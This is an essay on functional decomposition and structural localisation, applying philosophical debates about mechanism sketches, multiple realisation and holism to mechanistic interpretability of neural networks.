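# Functional decomposition and structural localisation in neural networks

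## Decomposition, localisation and the parts of a neural network

Functional decomposition means splitting what a system does into simpler functions that together produce it. Structural localisation means assigning each of those functions to an identifiable part of the system. For example, physiologists explain how the body transports oxygen by splitting the task into pumping blood, which the heart does, and carrying it, which the vessels do. Researchers now try the same with artificial neural networks, the trained programs behind chatbots and image classifiers. They propose that a network does a task in several simpler steps, and they look inside it for whatever carries out each step. This work is called mechanistic interpretability.

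Nobody has a diagram of a trained neural network like the circuit diagram an engineer uses to take a radio apart, and it is not obvious which things inside the network should count as its parts.

### The candidate parts

A neural network is a long calculation on lists of numbers. Its smallest working unit, the neuron, takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a stored number called a weight, and adds up the results. It then applies a fixed function to the sum, which often turns negative sums into zero. The result is the neuron's activity. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer's activity is the input to the next. The weights stay fixed after training, while activity changes with the input.

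Most large language models use a design called the transformer. It keeps a running list of numbers, the residual stream, for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the text. Attention heads move information between tokens: each head computes how strongly one position should draw on each of the others, then adds a blend of what those positions hold to the stream. Blocks of ordinary neurons, called MLPs, work on each position separately and add their results too. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, therefore write the stream after L layers as a sum:

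h(L) = h(0) + A(1) + M(1) + … + A(L) + M(L)

Here h(0) is the encoded input, A(k) is what the attention heads of layer k add, and M(k) is what that layer's MLP adds. The formula leaves out a rescaling step. Each term depends on the ones before it, so changing A(1) also changes most of the later terms, which makes it harder to study the terms one at a time.

The last candidate, a direction, is a fixed pattern across many numbers. Its strength on a given input is a weighted sum of those numbers, so no single number is enough to determine it. For two neurons and the direction (0.6, 0.8), activities of 3 and 4 give a strength of 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. Activities of 4 and −3 give a strength of zero, though both neurons are active.

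Neurons, heads and layers are the easiest parts of a network to name, but they match its functions rather poorly. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) calls dividing a network this way the naive approach. It cites studies in which single neurons and single heads respond to several unrelated things, and others which suggest that some representations span several layers. One proposed reason is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions of activity.

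No list of a neural network's parts and their functions exists because of how networks are trained. Training starts from more or less random weights. A program repeatedly runs the network on examples, scores the outputs, and adjusts every weight slightly to improve the score. In ordinary training the score depends only on the outputs, and no term in it favours neurons that perform only one task. Barez and colleagues write that developers decide "how models learn, but not what they learn". The result need not resemble anything a person would have designed. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer trained on modular addition, which is addition on a clock face, where 9 + 5 makes 2. People would do this with simple carries, but the network learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which represent numbers using waves. Researchers understood the method only in retrospect.

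### Functional analysis

Cummins's *Functional analysis* (1975), which asks what it takes to explain a capacity, is the usual starting point for the philosophy. Its plainest example is an assembly line. Suppose the line makes chairs. One worker cuts legs, another drills seats and a third glues the pieces together. If they do these things in the right order, they produce a chair, even if none of them could make one alone. We explain the line's capacity to make chairs by listing these simpler capacities and saying how they fit together, as a flow chart could. The worker who cuts legs may also whistle, but only cutting legs is that worker's function on the line, because the explanation of how the chairs are made doesn't appeal to the whistling.

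Cummins makes this precise by tying every function to an explanation. A part x has the function of doing F in a system s, relative to an analysis of s's capacity to do G, if and only if x can do F in s and the analysis adequately accounts for s's capacity to do G partly in terms of x's capacity to do F. Hearts both pump and make a noise, but we think of pumping as their function because it helps explain circulation, while the noise helps explain hardly anything. On this definition, a part can have different functions relative to different capacities. A neuron could have one function in the analysis of how a model translates and another in the analysis of how it adds, and both analyses would be legitimate.

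An analysis can be true but explain little. Each part of the circulatory system makes its own sound, and the sounds combine into a general circulatory noise, but this hardly explains the noise. For Cummins, an analysis becomes more interesting as the simpler capacities become less sophisticated than the one they explain and more different from it in kind, so that their organisation explains more. The same standard applies to networks. An analysis that reports only that each layer improves the answer a little is close to the circulatory noise example.

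The assembly line can mislead because its functions match its workers so neatly. In a later paper, *"How does it work?" vs. "What are the laws?"* (2000), Cummins warned against expecting such a match everywhere. A cook's capacity to bake a cake breaks down into further capacities of the whole cook. A person who multiplies 27 by 32 on paper multiplies 2 by 7 along the way, and later adds 5 and 1, yet so far as anyone knows no component of the person has the capacity to do either. Cummins therefore kept functional analysis separate from componential analysis, which divides the system itself into parts.

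An analysis must still be tied to the system, as an example in the same paper shows. Two machines multiply and give the same answers, but one uses the method of partial products taught in school and the other adds repeatedly. The adding machine takes twice as long to compute 24 × N as 12 × N, while the other machine's time increases roughly with the number of digits. So an analysis can describe a way of multiplying that is not the one a given machine uses. Cummins requires the analysis to end in capacities whose realisation we can explain by examining the system. Otherwise, we have no reason to suppose that it is an analysis of the capacity as that system has it.

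Programmers hardly notice this condition, since nobody can write a program for square roots without knowing how to compute them. But Cummins observed that one can train a network on a task one has no idea how to do, and still have little idea afterwards of how the network does it.

### From functions to parts

In *Discovering Complexity* (1993), Bechtel and Richardson used historical cases from fields such as cell biology and genetics to study how life scientists get from a system's functions to its parts. Decomposition, in their sense, separates a system into functional and structural components, and localisation assigns specific functions to specific structures. They treat the pair as a heuristic, a research strategy that often helps but sometimes fails. Different choices along the way lead scientists to different explanatory models.

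*The heuristic of decomposition and localization*, a paper on brain research that builds on their account, points out that the search can begin with either the parts or the functions. Work on neural networks divides in a similar way. In what Sharkey and colleagues call reverse engineering, researchers first break the network into components and then ask what each one does. In concept-based work, they start with a concept and look for components that correspond to it.

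If the strategy succeeds, it produces a description of a mechanism. *Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines mechanisms as entities and activities organised so that they produce regular changes from a starting condition to a finishing one, and a function as the role that an entity or activity plays in such a mechanism. Many philosophers now accept the looser definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), where a mechanism consists of parts whose activities and interactions are organised so as to be responsible for the phenomenon. This definition does not require the parts to be separable, whereas the philosopher Stuart Glennan had required parts that one could in principle take out and examine in another setting. Philosophers also disagree about functional analyses that name no parts. *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch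 Argument* reconstructs Piccinini and Craver's argument that such analyses are incomplete descriptions of mechanisms.

Near-decomposability is a standard explanation of why decomposition and localisation can work. A system is nearly decomposable if its parts interact strongly within groups and weakly between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the idea to Herbert Simon's *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969).

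Let the four variables form two pairs. At each step, a variable becomes 0.49 of itself, plus 0.49 of its partner, plus 0.01 of each of the other two. Start from (1, 0, 0, 0). One step gives (0.49, 0.49, 0.01, 0.01), so the members of each pair already agree. Call the shared values a and b. From then on

new a = 0.98a + 0.02b
new b = 0.02a + 0.98b

and by subtraction the new gap is 0.96 times the old one. Since 0.96 to the power of 17 is almost exactly one half, the gap takes about 17 steps to halve.

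| Step | Each member of the first pair | Each member of the second pair | Gap between pair averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.480 | 0.020 | 0.461 |
| 17 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.250 |
| 100 | 0.254 | 0.246 | 0.008 |

Someone who studied the first pair as though the second did not exist would expect both members to settle at 0.5 and stay there. This prediction is off by only 0.01 after one step, but by 0.125, a third of the true value, after 17 steps. Each pair therefore behaves almost as if it were alone for a short time, and over a longer time it is affected by the other pair only through that pair's average. Simon proposed that many complex systems behave this way.

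With proportions of 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2 instead, the members of a pair still agree after one step, but the gap between the pairs shrinks to a fifth of its size at every step. An observer who looks only at the first pair expects 0.5 but finds 0.3 after the first step, so there is no period in which the first pair can be understood by itself.

Near-decomposability does not by itself give a group of parts a function. The two pairs in the example are clearly separate groups, but neither has a function until somebody names a capacity of the whole that it helps to explain. Sources also disagree about whether the strategy depends on near-decomposability. *The heuristic of decomposition and localization* treats it as an assumption of the research, wherever the research starts. *Decomposing complexity*, a thesis on biochemical pathways, rejects the objection that pathways lack this structure, arguing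 that near-decomposability is the wrong type of modularity to apply.

### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation is one of the main sources of evidence for assigning a function to a part of a network. The experimenter removes the part's contribution, or replaces it with a constant such as the part's average activity, and observes how the output changes. If a language model without one attention head stops closing its brackets but otherwise writes as before, that is some evidence that the head is involved in closing brackets. It is not conclusive, because removing a part can also stop a function that other parts perform, as removing a fuse stops an assembly line.

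Activation patching, also called an interchange intervention, replaces a part's activity on one input with its activity on another. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with Paris and "The Colosseum is in" with Rome. The experimenter runs the Colosseum sentence and records one part's activity, then runs the Eiffel Tower sentence with that part's activity replaced by the recording. If the answer changes to Rome, the patched activity carried information that determines which city the model names. Ablating the same part might only have shown that the model answers badly without it.

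### Three strengths of demand

People who ask for functions to have a location in the system can mean quite different things by it.

The weakest demand, the existence requirement, is that some part must carry out each function, whether or not anyone knows which. Under this requirement, the schoolbook account of multiplying 27 by 32 is true of a particular person only if some part of that person's brain multiplies 2 by 7 and some part adds 5 and 1. Cummins's own condition is a little more lenient, because it lets the intermediate capacities belong to the whole person as long as the analysis ends in capacities whose realisation in the system we can explain.

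Under the stricter identification requirement, each function must be tied to a part that researchers can detect independently, even if that part is spread out or shared. For example, Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 a refusal direction in the residual stream of a language model, which experimenters can manipulate to steer the model towards or away from refusing a request. Such a direction may involve many of the stream's numbers, which other directions also use, but researchers can still measure its strength on a new input. Barez and colleagues caution that successful steering does not show that this direction is the model's only representation of refusal, or a complete one.

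The dedication requirement is the strictest, because each function must have its own part and each part must have only one function. Barez and colleagues describe a neuron for the concept "blue" whose activity would be high whenever the token was "blue" and close to zero otherwise. Raising its activity would push the output towards blue things, and lowering it would push the output away from them. Full dedication would also require that no other part performed the same function. A neuron that responded to both "blue" and legal citations would fail this requirement, though a direction that involves it might still satisfy the identification requirement.

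A result can bear on one of these claims without bearing on the others. A neuron with two functions is a counterexample to dedication but has no bearing on existence, and an ablation that changes nothing may count against one proposed location while leaving every other location open. There are therefore two questions about neural networks. The first is whether an explanation that splits a network's behaviour into functions is sound only if each function is realised by an identifiable part, and how strictly to read "identifiable". The second is whether trained networks, whose parts nobody designed for named functions, can meet that requirement.

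## Whether functional analyses are incomplete descriptions of mechanisms

Psychologists often explain a capacity with a diagram of boxes and arrows. To explain how people recognise faces, they might draw one box that stores the faces a person has seen and another that compares a new face with them. This is a functional analysis, and it doesn't mention the brain. The older view in philosophy, due mainly to Cummins and Jerry Fodor, is that it doesn't have to, because analysing functions and describing neural machinery are different kinds of explanation.

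In 2011 the philosophers Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver argued that a functional analysis is a mechanism sketch, a description of a mechanism that leaves out some of its structural parts. Piccinini had already posted the idea online for comments in *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches*, where he argued that the analysis becomes a full mechanistic explanation once someone fills in the missing structure. If they are right, a researcher who splits a network's behaviour into functions without saying which parts of the network perform them has not fully explained that behaviour.

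### Piccinini and Craver's argument

The argument starts from the premise that functions and structures constrain each other. Povich's *Mechanistic Explanation in Psychology* repeats an example in which a psychologist explains people's behaviour by positing two boxes, one for beliefs and one for desires. Whatever realises the boxes must distinguish beliefs from desires and treat them differently, since believing that it is raining and wanting it to rain lead to different behaviour. The analysis therefore rules out some machinery, and facts about the machinery can also rule out the analysis, because a given structure can perform only some functions.

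Piccinini and Craver's next premise is that a sub-capacity helps to explain a capacity only if specific components of the system, or specific configurations of components, have it. Without this link, sub-capacities may be "arbitrary partitions of the system's capacities", or may belong to a causal structure that the system could have had but doesn't. An example of an arbitrary partition is dividing face recognition into what happens in the first tenth of a second and what happens afterwards. The two pieces would add up to the whole capacity without explaining it.

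They also point out that two theories can posit different inner workings and still predict the same behaviour. *Psychology and Neuroscience. The Distinctness Question* quotes them making this point about task analyses, box diagrams and explanations by internal states. In each case they argue that if we accept any analysis that predicts behaviour, we can no longer distinguish an explanation from a good predictive model.

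Psychological explanations are functional analyses, functional analyses are mechanism sketches, and a mechanism sketch is an incomplete mechanistic explanation. Psychological explanations are therefore mechanistic explanations, though mostly incomplete ones.

How much this demands depends on what counts as a component. Piccinini and Craver accept that the neural machinery behind a belief may be vague, widely distributed and also serve other functions. Povich reports that they count any set of structural properties as a component if researchers can robustly detect it, which roughly means that several independent methods can find it. It needs no sharp boundary or single location. This amounts to the identification requirement, since components may overlap and serve several functions, but an unidentified structure is not enough.

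Povich denies that such a permissive definition makes everything a mechanism, and gives the concentration of a fluid as a counterexample. Concentration depends on how many particles the fluid contains, not on how they are arranged, so the fluid is only an aggregate. The parts of a mechanism have to be organised in a particular way. A trained network clearly meets this requirement, since shuffling its weights would ruin it.

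### Evidence from behaviour

Barrett replied in 2014 that functional analyses already assume that some part carries out each function. Cummins's assembly line, for example, has a place where each job gets done. If Piccinini and Craver ask for no more than this, their thesis is uncontroversial and not very interesting. If they want details about the parts and how they interact, Barrett sees no reason for an analysis to need them. In the terms used here, Barrett accepts the existence requirement and rejects the identification requirement.

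The disagreement is therefore mainly about evidence. Barrett thinks behaviour can give us enough reason to accept an analysis, and relies on the kind of case Cummins described, in which two machines multiply by different methods and can be told apart only by their timing. But Barrett also considers a machine that multiplies by partial products, calculates how long repeated addition would have taken, and delays its answer until then. An observer relying on timing would attribute the wrong method to it. Barrett responds that some cleverly chosen task might disable the delay, and that in any case we should be reluctant to believe in anything so complicated. The first suggestion is reasonable, though nothing guarantees that such a task exists. The reluctance would lead us to the wrong conclusion about this machine, because it really is that complicated.

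Such machines are rare, and behavioural evidence can be impressive. A commenter on Piccinini's post cited Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's work on puzzles in which letters stand for digits in a sum. Their account predicted how people would tackle the puzzles with around 90% accuracy, which the commenter thought would be a striking coincidence if the account explained nothing. That seems right. The accuracy is good evidence that people go through something like the steps Newell and Simon described, but it isn't evidence about which parts of the brain are involved.

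### Models whose components match no part

Weiskopf goes further than Barrett in *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation*, arguing that a good model can have components that don't correspond straightforwardly to parts of the brain.

One example is ALCOVE, a model of how people sort things into categories. It stores every remembered example as a point in a space whose dimensions are features such as size and colour. A new object activates the stored examples according to their similarity to it. These activate categories, and the model chooses the most active one. The model represents attention as a set of gates, one for each dimension. If colour matters for the task, its gate increases the influence of colour on similarity. Weiskopf doubts that anything in the brain corresponds to these gates. A gate represents an effect of attention on categorisation, and this effect need not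 occur at any particular place in the brain.

JIM, a model of object recognition, needs distant cells to fire in step, so its designers gave it special links that carry signals at effectively infinite speed. They acknowledged that this is incorrect but still expected to need the links in later versions. The links stand in for a real effect, since something in the brain does synchronise distant regions, but they don't correspond to any real component, and adding detail to the model will not change that.

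A mechanist could answer that whatever has these effects is a component, however spread out. Weiskopf objects that the machinery that stores ALCOVE's examples might include large portions of the neocortex, which would also belong to many other mechanisms. It would then be hard to say where one mechanism stops and another begins, and unclear what we would still learn by calling something a mechanism. Povich considers this a practical problem that better methods can ease. For example, neuroscientists can combine a psychological model with brain imaging to see how the model's components map onto distributed regions.

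Weiskopf also uses Craver's own criteria for real parts against him, arguing that attentional gates meet all four. Craver proposed that a real part has a stable cluster of properties, that independent methods can detect it, that experimenters can manipulate it, and that it exists under normal conditions and not only in illness. Attention has a stable effect on how similar things seem. It shows up both in how people categorise things and in which features they fail to notice, and experimenters can change it with rewards or distractions. It is also a normal part of thinking.

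This shows that researchers can detect and manipulate attention as a capacity of a person. It doesn't identify a set of structural properties that has the capacity, which Piccinini and Craver asked for. Weiskopf's argument is therefore more effective against someone who says that only parts can meet Craver's four conditions than against someone who thinks that meeting them is not enough.

Weiskopf also objects that the demand for structure may never end. If a model is incomplete until we know how its components work, we will also need to know how their components work, and so on. Povich replies that saying what performs a function is different from saying how it does so. For example, someone who discovered that one attention head in a language model keeps track of open brackets would have tied that function to a part, even without knowing how the head does it. This is enough to meet the identification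 requirement, so the requirement doesn't lead to a regress.

### Multiple realisation

The traditional argument for keeping functional analysis separate from structure is based on multiple realisation, the idea that quite different structures can perform the same function. If they can, an analysis that leaves structure out may apply to all of them.

Barberis (2013), in *Functional Analyses, Mechanistic Explanations, and Explanatory Tradeoffs*, uses Weiskopf's example of the eyes of horseshoe crabs and vertebrates. The crab's compound eye consists of simple units connected to their neighbours, while the vertebrate retina has several layers and many more cell types. Both use lateral inhibition, in which an active receptor reduces the activity of its neighbours. This can produce Mach bands, the light and dark stripes that people see at the ends of a brightness gradient.

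To see why, suppose seven receptors in a row receive light of brightness 10, 10, 10, 20, 30, 30 and 30, with the end values continuing on either side. Each receptor's output is its own brightness minus a fifth of its two neighbours' combined brightness.

| Receptor | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Output | 6 | 6 | 4 | 12 | 20 | 18 | 18 |

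The dark stripe appears at the third receptor, which receives as much light as the first two but has a lower output because it has a brighter neighbour. The bright stripe appears at the fifth receptor, which has a higher output than the sixth and seventh because it has a darker neighbour than they do. The explanation works for any eye that does this subtraction, whatever its cells are like.

Jaegwon Kim had replied to arguments of this type in 1992, using the example of jade. Jade is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which look alike and are both hard to deform. Finding some further property in many pieces of jadeite gives us little reason to expect it in nephrite, because the two have different causal powers. Kim concluded that when very different structures realise a function, we can't safely generalise from one to another, and generalisations about the function would really be about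 some particular structure.

Kim's reply seems right about much of what a biologist might learn from the crab's eye, such as which chemicals stop it working. It is less convincing about the stripes, because anything that subtracts in this way will produce them.

Multiple realisation doesn't refute Piccinini and Craver either, since they accept that different neural structures can perform the same psychological function. But it does challenge their view that leaving out structure makes an explanation worse. Barberis develops this challenge using work by the philosophers John Matthewson and Michael Weisberg on the trade-off between precision and generality. Adding detail to a description can only shrink the set of possible systems it fits. For example, a description that mentions only lateral inhibition fits both kinds of eye. Adding that each inhibiting unit has its own cluster of light-sensitive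 cells around a central cell makes the description more precise, but excludes the vertebrates.

If mechanists value generality, they should accept that an analysis can leave out structure and still be a perfectly good explanation. If they don't, functional analysis has an aim that mechanistic explanation lacks, so it is hard to see a functional analysis as merely an incomplete mechanistic explanation.

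Craver seems to accept the first option. He argued that abstract diagrams of the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, reveal regularities that more precise ones hide. Povich, who otherwise defends the mechanists, also concedes that some functional analyses may be complete enough not to count as sketches. He suggests that Piccinini and Craver should perhaps call functional analyses "how-possibly" models, meaning conjectures about how a system might work that still need testing. On that reading, finding the parts is one way to confirm an analysis, and an analysis can be correct before anyone has found them.

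### A search through memory

*Mechanism or Bust?* (Shapiro, 2017) defends functional explanation with a memory experiment by the psychologist Saul Sternberg. Sternberg gave people a list of numbers and, after a delay, showed them a test number. They pulled one lever if the number had been on the list and another if it had not. People took equally long to give either answer.

Suppose the list has six numbers and each comparison takes 40 milliseconds. People who stop at the first match will need one to six comparisons when the number is on the list, or 3.5 on average, which takes 140 milliseconds. When it isn't on the list, they will need all six, which takes 240 milliseconds. Their "yes" answers should therefore be about 100 milliseconds faster. Sternberg found no such difference and concluded that people go through the whole list even after finding the number.

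This analysis explains why people didn't take longer when the number was missing. It describes only what they did and in what order. Shapiro argues that we don't need to know which neurons were involved, and that seems right, at least for this question.

The experiment leaves other questions about the search open. People would also take equally long either way if they compared the test number with all six entries at once and answered when the slowest comparison finished. One could test this with longer lists, which should then take about as long. But if the comparisons slowed each other down, longer lists would still take longer. Piccinini and Craver worried about this situation, in which two accounts of the inner workings are hard to tell apart from behaviour alone. A functional claim can thus completely answer one question about a system and still leave us uncertain about how the system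 works.

### What survives of the argument

In *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument* (2025), Rumana tries to rescue the argument by limiting it. Rumana concedes that it fails for explanations of general types of behaviour, because the functions may stay the same while the structures vary. It also fails for explanations of why one thing happened rather than another. To explain why Socrates died rather than lived, it is enough to say that his drink contained poison. Sternberg's question about timing is also of this kind.

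The remaining explanations are of a single event as a whole, such as one participant's response on one trial. According to Rumana, these should cover everything that made any difference to the event, including both the parts of the brain and what they did. A functional analysis and a mechanistic explanation of such an event would represent the same dependencies, so they are the same kind of explanation if representing the same dependencies is enough to make them so.

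This is much less than Piccinini and Craver wanted. Scientists rarely explain everything about a single event, and Rumana admits that they lack the resources to do so. Interpretability researchers often ask why one thing happened rather than another. They may use activation patching, for instance, to find out why a model answered Rome rather than Paris. Rumana's version of the argument gives them no reason to think that a purely functional answer to such a question must be incomplete.

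Rumana thinks that even the limited argument may fail, depending on what a task is. Functional analyses in psychology explain how people get answers right. In Sternberg's experiment, the correct lever depends on the instructions and on facts that don't depend on anybody's brain. Marks on paper form digits, the digits stand for numbers, and the test number either is or isn't on the list. The participant, meanwhile, takes in the marks, represents the numbers, works out whether the test number was on the list, reaches a verdict and pulls a lever. Rumana argues that a functional analysis explains correct answers by showing how the participant's steps track the steps in the task, whereas a mechanistic explanation covers only what happens in the participant.

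If Rumana is right about this, functional analysis is a separate kind of explanation. But some philosophers would say that a task is just what a mechanism does, or what it evolved to do. In that case the task adds nothing new and the limited argument stands. Rumana prefers the first view but doesn't claim to have proved it. That view seems natural enough for a network trained on clock-face addition, since 9 + 5 makes 2 there whatever the network answers. It is less clear what makes a language model's continuation of a story correct.

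*The Distinctness Question* raises a different objection. It accepts Piccinini and Craver's reasons but denies that they support the conclusion that functional analyses are mechanism sketches. It reads that conclusion as a claim about what psychologists are actually doing when they draw their boxes. The reasons, however, concern what psychologists ought to do if they want good explanations, which doesn't show that they always do it.

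To find out what psychologists are doing, one would have to look at their work, for example by checking whether they replace functional terms with neural ones as neuroscience advances. Catherine Stinson has described cases from research on attention and memory in which they didn't. *Psychology and Neuroscience. The Distinctness Question* doesn't treat these cases as refuting the view that functional analyses are incomplete descriptions of mechanisms, because psychologists might mean to refer to neural structures without ever naming them.

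This objection matters less for neural networks than for psychology. Someone who asks when an analysis of a network is sound is asking for a norm, and it matters little whether researchers already follow it. But the norm still needs a justification, and Piccinini and Craver's best one is that behaviour may fit several analyses equally well. This is a good reason to look for evidence inside the system whenever rival analyses remain, but it does not show that every function must have a known part before an analysis is sound.

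### When researchers can read every weight

Two papers from 2024 apply the mechanistic strategy to AI. Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook, in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that explaining aspects of an AI system separately doesn't show how the system works as a whole. They want AI researchers to use the coordinated strategies that life scientists use to discover mechanisms. Marcin Rabiza's *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* describes the steps as decomposition, localisation and recomposition. In recomposition, researchers put the parts back together to see how they produce the behaviour. Rabiza counts neurons, layers, circuits and patterns of activity among the possible components.

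Psychologists have had good reason to leave structure out of their analyses, because they had limited access to it. Sternberg, for example, could not observe individual neurons while people searched their memories. Researchers who have a network's weights can read every one of them, record all its activity on any input, and change whatever they like, so they can't cite a lack of access when they offer an analysis without parts. If they could read the program of the machine that waits before answering, they would soon find the instructions for waiting.

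Two networks that start from different random weights usually finish training with different weights, even if they learn the same task. A functional analysis meant to apply to both must leave out these differences, just as an account of lateral inhibition leaves out the differences between eyes.

Researchers with access to a network's internals must also choose which parts to use when describing it. If two neurons have activities of 3 and 4, the direction (0.6, 0.8) has a strength of 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, and the direction (0.8, −0.6) has a strength of 0.8 × 3 − 0.6 × 4 = 0. The same state therefore has two active components when described by neurons but only one when described by these directions. Both descriptions are exact, and either can be calculated from the other.

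An experimenter can measure and change the directions as reliably as the neurons, so Piccinini and Craver's definition of a component allows both. Infinitely many other pairs of directions would do equally well. The more freely researchers may choose among them, the easier it is to find a part for whatever function they had in mind, and the less significant it is to find one.

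## Arguments that distributed systems have no separate working parts

Piccinini and Craver expected researchers who looked inside a system to find components with the capacities that a good analysis posits. Some philosophers and neuroscientists, whom their critics call holists, think many complex systems have no such components. Silberstein and Chemero (2012), in *Constraints on Localization and Decomposition as Explanatory Strategies in the Biological Sciences*, argue that localisation and decomposition define mechanistic explanation, and that some explanations in systems neuroscience violate both. Mechanists would then have to admit counterexamples or stretch their definition to include these explanations.

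### The holist inference

Holists start from the ways a part can depend on its surroundings. *Getting over Atomism* (Burnston, 2021), a reply to holists, calls a system context-sensitive if events outside a part can change the part's function. The function may also depend on finely timed interactions with other parts, or on the pattern of connections in the whole network.

The philosopher Charles Rathkopf emphasises the pattern of connections. One measure of this is betweenness centrality, the proportion of shortest routes between other points that pass through a given point. Suppose six towns form two triangles, ABC and DEF, and the only road between the triangles runs from C to D. The shortest route goes through C for six of the ten pairs of towns that don't include it, so its betweenness is 60%. Building a road from A to F lowers the figure to 20% (counting a tie between two routes as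 half), although nothing in C changes. A traffic engineer could explain why C used to have jams without knowing anything else about the town.

Rathkopf thinks that global measures like this provide the explanations in large systems of interacting parts. Scientists can't develop a theory of each subsystem separately and then combine the predictions, because these systems are far from nearly decomposable. Rathkopf, Silberstein and Chemero all accept that simpler systems can be decomposed.

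Holists argue that the functions of parts in complex systems change with context, so these systems don't decompose, and that they therefore can't be explained mechanistically, because mechanistic explanation requires decomposition. This argument depends on a premise that holists often leave unstated, that a system decomposes only if each part has its own function that stays the same in different contexts. Burnston accepts that functions change, and even that mechanistic explanation requires decomposition, but rejects the unstated premise.

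### Atomism and contextual decomposition

Burnston calls the rejected view atomism and divides it into two theses. According to intrinsicality, we should be able to specify a part's function with only limited reference to the rest of the system. A muscle fibre can't move a hand without a hand and a signal from a nerve, but on an atomist view these affect whether the fibre can do its job without changing what the job is. According to priority, the intrinsic functions of the parts explain what the system does, so researchers should isolate the parts before studying how they interact.

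Together the theses imply that each part has one function. If a part had two, something outside it would have to determine which one it performed and when, and the explanation would no longer run only from the parts to the whole. This implication is close to the dedication requirement. Burnston quotes, for example, Weiskopf's 2016 description of a mechanism's discrete parts, "each of which carries out a dedicated function".

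The alternative, contextual decomposition, has two conditions. We must be able to say what function a part performs within a given context, and the functions of different parts must vary between contexts in different ways. Burnston's main example is MT, an area of the visual cortex that neuroscientists used to describe as representing motion. Later experiments showed that its activity also predicts how animals judge depth, and that electrically stimulating it can alter these judgements. MT is unlikely to be two areas, one for motion and one for depth, because 94% of its cells respond selectively to both. A broader description, such as "processes visual information", would cover both functions but would also fit the neighbouring areas. So MT fails the dedication requirement but meets the identification requirement, since researchers can locate it and say what it represents in each context.

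Feedback between two regions also makes it hard to say which one is doing what. The neuroscientist Luiz Pessoa made this point about the brain regions involved in unlearning a fear. Boone, Van Rooy and De Brigard, in *Not Every Thing Must Go*, reply with the example of shivering. When the body cools, signals from its temperature sensors reach the hypothalamus, which stops inhibiting a pathway to the spinal cord. Neurons there make the muscles contract, and the contractions produce heat. When the sensors register the rise in temperature, the inhibition returns and the shivering stops. Each stage affects every other stage through the loop, yet each has a definite job, and physiologists discovered those jobs by decomposition.

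Boone and colleagues also object to Pessoa's apparent view that decomposition has failed if we can't predict the whole from the parts. Mechanics often need detailed tests to find out why a car won't start, even though the car's parts explain the fault. The objection seems right, and it also weakens Rathkopf's argument, which relies on scientists being unable to combine the predictions of separate theories. But shivering is a reflex, and decomposing it successfully doesn't show that memory or reasoning will decompose too. Boone and colleagues think memory and reasoning probably will, though perhaps into functions that match none of our familiar psychological categories.

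### Several functions at different frequencies

If a part can have several functions, something must select the right one. Burnston proposes that the brain does this partly by multiplexing, or sending several signals through the same cells. The summed electrical activity of a patch of brain tissue rises and falls in rhythms of different frequencies, and individual cells can fire in time with a particular rhythm or at a particular point in its cycle. A cell that fires equally often in response to light and to dark can't distinguish them by its firing rate. But if it fires at the peak of a slow rhythm for dark and at the trough of a faster one for light, other cells sensitive to these rhythms could respond differently to the two.

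Burnston's clearest case is an experiment on monkeys by Ryan Canolty and colleagues. In one task the monkeys reached for a target with an arm, and in the other they moved a computer cursor through an electrode in the brain. The experimenters placed the electrode over cells in the motor cortex that were already involved in reaching, so the same cells contributed to both tasks. The relation between each cell's firing and the beta rhythm (12 to 30 cycles a second) differed between the tasks but was reliable within each.

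Contextual decomposition can easily accommodate this, because the cells help to move an arm in one context and a cursor in the other. But the experimenters gave the cells the second function by connecting them to the cursor, so it isn't much of a discovery. They did discover the change in rhythm, but the correlation doesn't show whether the rhythm selects the function or only accompanies it.

A holist might add that whatever changes the rhythm lies outside the motor cortex, so the function still depends on the whole brain. Burnston answers with a memory study in which people drove around a virtual town delivering passengers to shops, and later had to recall either which shops were closer together or which they had visited first. In both tasks, activity in the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus, synchronised with activity in prefrontal and parietal areas. The frequency was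 1 to 4 cycles a second when people recalled distances and 7 to 10 when they recalled order.

The researchers also calculated betweenness centrality for each region. The medial temporal lobe scored highest in both tasks, while prefrontal areas scored higher for order and parietal areas for distance. They took these results as evidence that the medial temporal lobe coordinates the rhythm for the other regions. They therefore used a global measure to propose a function for a part, which is hard to reconcile with Rathkopf's view that such measures belong to a completely different strategy of explanation. Similarly, in the example of the six towns, C's betweenness is a reason to say that C carries the traffic between the triangles.

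Burnston admits that most of this evidence is correlational, though some comes from interventions. In rats, for example, disrupting the synchrony between the hippocampus and the prefrontal cortex impaired memory formation. This shows that the synchrony matters for memory, but not that a change of frequency switches a region from one function to another.

### Whether contexts can multiply freely

Contextual decomposition may be too easy to achieve. Suppose someone records a neuron's activity on 100 inputs and treats each input as a separate context. They can then list a function for every context, such as raising the output by 0.4 on input 37. Another neuron will have a different list. These lists meet both of Burnston's conditions, but they can't be used to predict what either neuron will do on a new input.

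If there are only two contexts, English text and French text, a researcher could form a hypothesis about what the neuron does from ten inputs in each language and test it on the other eighty, any of which might show it to be wrong. The decomposition therefore makes testable predictions only if there are fewer contexts than observations and the researcher can tell which context an input belongs to before measuring the neuron.

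Burnston's two conditions don't include this, but the discussion of MT comes close to it. The area represents depth whether an object is moving or still, so we can expect it to represent the depth of new objects of either kind. Burnston also calls such descriptions open, because researchers can add a context when an area does something they can't otherwise account for. This is reasonable, as MT shows, but a researcher who adds a context after every failed prediction will never have to give up a description.

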